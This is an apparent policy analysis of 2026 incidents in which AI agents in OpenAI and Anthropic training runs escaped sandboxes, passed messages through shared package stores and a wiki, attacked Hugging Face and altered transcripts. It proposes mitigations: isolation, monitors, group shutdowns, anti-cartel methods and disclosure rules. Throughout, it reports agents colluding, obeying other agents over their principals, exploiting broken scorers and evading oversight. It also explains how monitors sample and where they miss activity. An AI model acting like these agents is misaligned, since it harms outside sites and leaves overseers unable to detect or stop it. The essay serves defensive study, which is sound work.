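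The check takes a lot of work for difficult tasks, because somebody has to find a working solution to each one. An easier method would be to drop every task that no model has solved. In ExploitGym, this would have removed more than a fifth of the tasks, including any that were solvable but very hard, and developers need those to find the limits of a new model. It would also have kept any impossible tasks that models had passed in some unintended way.

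Anthropic also checks the tasks it trains its models on. In April 2026 it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and scorers that models could fool. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer.

Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of these faulty environments to see how they would affect it. In simulated security tests, some of which drew on the Hugging Face and AISI incidents, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training didn't go as far, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. This is good evidence that faulty training tasks can cause such behaviour. But the model was exposed to far more faulty environments than it would be in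 a normal training mix, and another language model simulated the results of everything the agent did.

Some impossible tasks will get through any check, so agents also need an acceptable way to stop. OpenAI is making more use of graders that reward a model for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Whether this works depends on what else would earn a reward. Suppose a pass is worth 1 and a correct report is worth r. The agent thinks the task is broken with probability b, and that cheating would pass with probability h. Reporting then pays better than cheating if:

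$$br > h$$

For illustration, if r = 0.5 and b = 0.9, reporting is worth 0.45, which is more than a trick the agent expects to work 40% of the time but less than one it expects to work half the time. On ExploitGym, where cheating worked, an agent that understood the scorer would have had little reason to report anything. A scorer therefore has to detect cheating as well as reward reports. It also has to identify which tasks are broken, or agents could earn r by declaring every hard task impossible.

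Developers can get around the last problem by breaking some tasks on purpose. Before releasing a model, Anthropic now also tests it on a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution, because it found no sign of misbehaviour as severe as this summer's in its earlier audits.

### Instructions and training

Anthropic now recommends that testers write "You should not access the internet" in a model's instructions instead of "You do not have internet access". The first sentence still applies if the environment differs from what the tester expected. The recommendation follows three incidents, which Anthropic disclosed on July 30, in which its models got into real computer systems during security tests in another organisation's environment. The models had been told they had no internet access, but someone had left the connection open by mistake. Anthropic thinks this may have led the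 models to doubt that the systems they reached were real.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. That reduction may not be enough at the scale of these tests. If a model would otherwise make an attempt in 5% of 20,000 runs, a hundredfold reduction lowers the number of runs with an attempt from 1,000 to 10, and a single agent can start a message board. Adding these protections also changes what the test measures, since developers remove them to find out what a model could do without them.

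OpenAI is also training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. One agent on the July board had reasoned that it shouldn't run code on Hugging Face's systems, but when another agent posted a "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it treated the message as authorisation. The new training environments are meant to teach models to keep to their original task even when they find exposed logins or other agents try to persuade them to abandon it.

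Training of this kind could teach models to hide their cooperation instead of stopping it. Anthropic modified the monitor it uses in training so that models would have less incentive to evade it. OpenAI makes a related recommendation in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 29. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends that automated graders not see a model's chain of thought, because the model might otherwise learn to write reasoning that earns a better grade.

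OpenAI still wants models that work well together. It believes the unauthorised messages began as a side effect of training with its delegation tools, so the new training has to teach models to cooperate when they have permission and to work alone otherwise. A model that learned too much distrust would perform worse in products that rely on delegation.

### Stores that agents can't share

Giving each run its own copy of the package store would have prevented the Artifactory board. An agent could still have created a directory named after its problem, but only that agent would have seen it. OpenAI has removed potentially vulnerable shared services from its research systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), and Anthropic has retired some of its own.

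This gives up the main benefit of a shared cache, which is that one download serves every run. A developer could keep most of that benefit by filling the cache in advance and giving agents read-only access. But this could create a new kind of impossible task, one that requires a package nobody thought to include.

A cheaper compromise is to have small groups of runs share a store. With 20,000 runs on one store, about 200 million pairs of agents could exchange messages. Splitting the runs into groups of 20 reduces that to 190,000 pairs and limits any board to 20 members. The developer would also have to delete each store when its group finished, so that nothing passed to later runs. Clearing the messages would work in this setup because the next group would use a different store.

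The measure fails if the developer overlooks a shared service, as OpenAI did with Artifactory. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend having models attack every service that an agent could touch during training. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models trying to reach the internet, escape their environment or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. These are the right things to test, but a small number of runs can easily miss a channel that only a few agents in thousands would find. Telling the models to look for channels should make them considerably more likely to find one.

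### Requests that leave the sandbox

The wiki agents got around their read-only access because the rule filtered requests by type. A better filter would check what each request does. For example, it could allow only the sites a task needs, or block requests that contain long passages the agent wrote.

Such a filter would have stopped most of the posts on DSEWiki. It would also interfere with ordinary work, since search queries are also text that the agent composes. It could not stop every message, because even a plain page request may leave a line in a log that other agents can read, as at Vanderbilt.

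OpenAI now considers it responsible to train its frontier models without live internet access. Anthropic blocks all outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, and it wants security tests to allow only one connection, to the model itself. These restrictions give models less practice on the live web, where many of them will later work. Saved copies of web pages could replace some of that practice, as long as they don't come from a shared cache that fetches new pages on request. Such a cache would have the same weakness as Artifactory.

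A total block can also fail. In September, one of OpenAI's models reached the live internet during training because of a mistake in the system that translates website names into network addresses. For this reason, Anthropic asks testers to check that the sandbox is closed before every evaluation, and both companies now combine several barriers. Anthropic admits that in the July 30 incidents it had relied largely on the configuration of a single environment.

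### What isolation gives up, and permitted channels

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) points out that restricting communication may prevent collusion but also hinders legitimate cooperation. The agent that wrote the first note in Artifactory in May was asking for a protein file, a reasonable request to make of a colleague. Agents that can't share such files have to repeat one another's work.

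An alternative is to give agents a channel and record everything on it. Idowu and colleagues recommend logging each message, its time and route, and every instance of an agent reading or writing shared memory. They also suggest limiting messages to information the task requires. Unlike investigators of the July board, overseers would then know where to look and could read messages in a consistent format.

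Agents that are allowed to cooperate need a reliable way to share files, as an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September shows. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes a group of agents that OpenAI had told in April 2026 to complete a workbook together, using only local files. They had trouble passing files to one another, so one agent uploaded the files to the public internet and shared the link. A reliable file-sharing channel would probably have prevented the upload.

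Permitted channels are better suited to work than to tests, where sharing answers spoils the results. An agent taking a test could still have a channel for reporting faults to the people or software running the test. Permitting a channel for some tasks does not stop agents from looking for one during others. If OpenAI is right about how this habit began, its models learned it by practicing with permitted channels.

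### Watching the store as well as the runs

Developers need to notice quickly when the barriers fail. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a monitoring system that OpenAI presented on October 29. Small classifiers check the model's internal activity for suspicious patterns. A second model reviews what they flag by reading the agent's recent reasoning and tool use. If it finds a problem, an investigating agent reconstructs the sequence of events and can run code to examine the evidence. For training runs of the most advanced models, the system skips the classifiers and goes straight to the reviewing model.

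For other activity, the reviewer also gets a random 5% of what the classifiers let through. If they miss n pieces of related misbehaviour, the chance that at least one ends up in this sample is:

$$1-0.95^n$$

If 5% of pieces are checked at random, the chance of checking at least one is 5% for a single piece and about 92% for 50. Random checks are therefore much more likely to catch a busy group than a lone agent, provided the reviewer recognises what it sees.

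All this monitoring is expensive. Help Net Security puts the cost at roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use.

OpenAI tested the system by replaying the July records. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in this test the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This result probably overstates how well the system would have worked in July, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors. The escape in September is a better test. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later.

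The layers that NDTV Profit describes examine agents one at a time, although the investigator can follow one agent over a long period. Monitoring the shared store would add a different kind of check. In July a very simple monitor might have been enough, because ordinary package use accounted for so little of the cache's contents. An alarm that compared the number of new entries with the number of packages agents had requested would have gone off without reading any messages.

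Idowu and colleagues propose separate overseer agents that look for coordination across a whole system, and random audits so that agents can't predict when someone is checking. The main difficulty is telling coordination from coincidence, because copies of one model often do the same thing at the same time without communicating, which can set off false alarms. Agents that learn what the monitor looks for may also change how they cooperate.

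Monitors also need reliable records. Agents altered some of the July transcripts, and OpenAI's September guidelines recommend storing transcripts so that nobody can edit them afterward. A reset can still erase anything the system hasn't saved yet.

Someone also has to act on what the monitors find. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, but the people who led the response in July did not know about it. The company says it has since set clearer rules on when staff must raise a concern and who can stop a run.

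### Stopping the whole group

OpenAI's system aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A one-hour response would have been fast enough on July 11, when more than 11 hours passed between the first leak of Hugging Face's internal files and the first commands that agents ran there. But some decisions on the board took minutes, and OpenAI eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown automatically.

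Anthropic already uses a classifier to monitor single runs of its security tests for attempts to break out and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier detects either, it blocks the action before it takes place, ends the task and alerts a person.

Ending one run does little to stop a group of agents that keeps its plans on a shared board. When many agents stopped at once early on July 12, the others kept posting. An effective shutdown has to end every run that can reach the board, along with any scripts the agents left running. It also has to revoke the logins they collected and shut down any machine they control elsewhere, such as the Modal sandbox. The board itself has to go offline too, because new agents can pick up whatever earlier ones left there.

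An automatic group stop would be disruptive if it went off by mistake. If a monitor wrongly flags one run in 100,000, the chance of at least one false flag in 20,000 runs is about 18%. Requiring flags from two different runs would lower the chance of a false stop to about 2%. These figures assume that mistakes are independent, which is optimistic for copies of one model. A developer could test its stop with a drill in which harmless test agents leave messages and scripts behind and staff try to shut everything down.

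The broadest stops so far have been human decisions to pause work. After the July attack, OpenAI paused research in which models could run code or use tools with internet access, then allowed it to resume case by case. In August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It paused training of its most capable models again in September after an agent got around its internet restrictions. It also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had shown more deception than its predecessor and tended to exceed its permissions. Anthropic paused external security tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments.

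OpenAI says the August measures caused significant costs and delays. In the longer term, it plans to require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to proceed. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases. The company calls this plan an aspiration, and its September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts the plan would be enough but thinks carrying it out in full would be a huge improvement on current practice.

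### Methods from the fight against cartels

Firms that fix prices present regulators with a similar problem, since each firm's behaviour may look innocent on its own. Idowu and colleagues sort the methods that people use against such collusion into five groups and suggest a version of each for AI agents:

| Method | Version for AI agents | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Lower scores, loss of tools, exclusion | Finding out which agent was responsible |
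| Leniency and whistleblowing | Rewards for the first agent to report | False reports |
| Monitoring and audits | Logs, overseer agents, random checks | Copies that act alike by coincidence |
| Market design | Limited messages, a mix of models | Less useful cooperation |
| Governance | Independent audits, gradual deployment, an off switch | Too many interactions for people to review |

Sanctions have some experimental support. Idowu and colleagues cite a simulation by Chica and others in which simple learning programs set prices on competing platforms. The programs learned to collude, but when the researchers penalised prices above the market average, collusion fell towards zero as the penalty grew. However, messages between language models are much harder to score than prices. Punishing an agent after its run has ended also achieves nothing unless the penalty affects how its model behaves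 in future.

Leniency is the most interesting of these ideas for a case like the July board. Competition authorities often spare the first cartel member to confess, which gives every member a reason to confess first. Only a few agents in July considered telling a person, and none did. A reward and an easy way to report might have led one of them to do so, and one report would have been enough to reveal the board.

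The comparison with cartels has limits, though. A firm can win customers by betraying its partners, but one agent's pass on ExploitGym took nothing from the others, so the reward would have to be their only reason to report. Agents might then take turns colluding and reporting. Idowu and colleagues also question whether a model that drifted into collusion through training would have anything to confess, since it may not represent its behaviour as collusion.

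Several of the market-design measures assume that the developer runs the platform where agents meet. A platform can regularly give agents new names so that they can't form lasting partnerships, but OpenAI couldn't have done this on a board it didn't know existed. Mixing models from different companies would work on any platform, and Idowu and colleagues cite a study in which it reduced collusion. But it isn't possible when the runs are meant to train or test one model.

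### Reporting to people outside

On September 16, OpenAI published the disclosure rules it had promised after the wiki story. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports on earlier incidents, including the shared workbook. Any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams decide whether to make it public. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

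- OpenAI aims to publish a case that is ready for disclosure within six business days.
- A case that needs a minor investigation should take no more than 12.
- A complex case has no fixed deadline.

The most serious cases will therefore often take the longest to report. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), OpenAI would have put the Hugging Face attack on the slow track, which is intended particularly for cases that involve third parties. The German wiki also belonged to a third party, and the slow track would have set no deadline for reporting it. Under the 12-day limit, counted from June 26, when OpenAI's addresses visited the site in large numbers, a report would have come out in mid-July, about seven weeks before outsiders published theirs.

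OpenAI's disclosure framework covers misbehaviour that falls short of a security breach. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI had given the lack of a breach as one reason for not disclosing the wiki case. But the framework is voluntary, and OpenAI decides what to publish and warns that its reports don't indicate how often such behaviour occurs.

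Existing rules do not clearly cover message boards and wikis that agents set up themselves. The European code of practice that OpenAI has signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* argues that a wiki full of agents' notes does not fit neatly into either category. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company handles its duties under Californian and European law, applies to models it has released, and to internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from getting around oversight. The Artifactory board might qualify, but a rule that named unauthorised communication between agents would remove the doubt. OpenAI says it is working on ways to report incidents to the US government.

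Mandatory reports would take up developers' time and embarrass them, and a broad rule could overwhelm the authorities with trivial cases. But the reports could also help other developers find their own incidents. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar points out that the company's earliest known incident went undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic began checking its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

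Outside investigators can check what a company chooses to report. Anthropic plans to work with METR to review its incidents, as OpenAI did, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. Idowu and colleagues recommend external audits before a company expands a system of many agents, not only after something goes wrong. They also say the teams that improve a model's performance should not set the thresholds for detecting collusion. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. It could write common rules, though its founders would be among the companies that have to follow them.

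### Liability, identification and old websites

Disclosure doesn't compensate people for the damage agents cause. DSEWiki's moderator spent weeks deleting pages, and it is unclear who would have to pay for such work. Under a negligence rule, a site's owner would have to show that the developer had not taken reasonable care, whereas under strict liability the owner would only have to show that the developer's agents had caused the damage. Idowu and colleagues worry that sanctions could unfairly punish companies for group behaviour that nobody programmed. That is a reason to be cautious about fines, but a weaker reason to be cautious about charging developers for cleanup, because they launched the agents and could have prevented the damage far more easily than a volunteer.

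A site owner first has to know whose agents they are. A developer could route all its agents' web traffic through a gateway that attaches a signed label to each request, naming the company and a contact address. Idowu and colleagues raise the problem that anyone can copy or slightly alter an agent and give it a new identity. The label avoids this problem because it wouldn't have to identify the individual run. With these labels, the wiki's moderator could have complained to OpenAI in May. But agents that escape without going through the gateway would carry no label, and other people could use unlabelled agents on purpose. Site owners might also block every labelled agent, including useful ones, which would give developers a reason not to take part.

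Owners of old websites can protect themselves to some extent. Helmut Leitner's password on DSEWiki stops agents that don't have it, but it also ends open editing. A daily limit on edits would preserve some openness. On DSEWiki, a limit of 20 edits a day would hardly have affected the few human users, and it would have cut the busiest week from about 13,000 edits to 140. Agents could still have shared a fair number of answers, but the moderator could have deleted them in two evenings.

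Owners who find agents' posts should save the logs and edit history before deleting anything. The researchers who reported the wiki rebuilt its deleted pages from that history, according to SiliconANGLE, and the log of visitors' addresses was the best evidence of a link to OpenAI. But many old sites no longer have anyone who would notice a sudden rise in edits, so protecting them depends mostly on the companies that run the agents.
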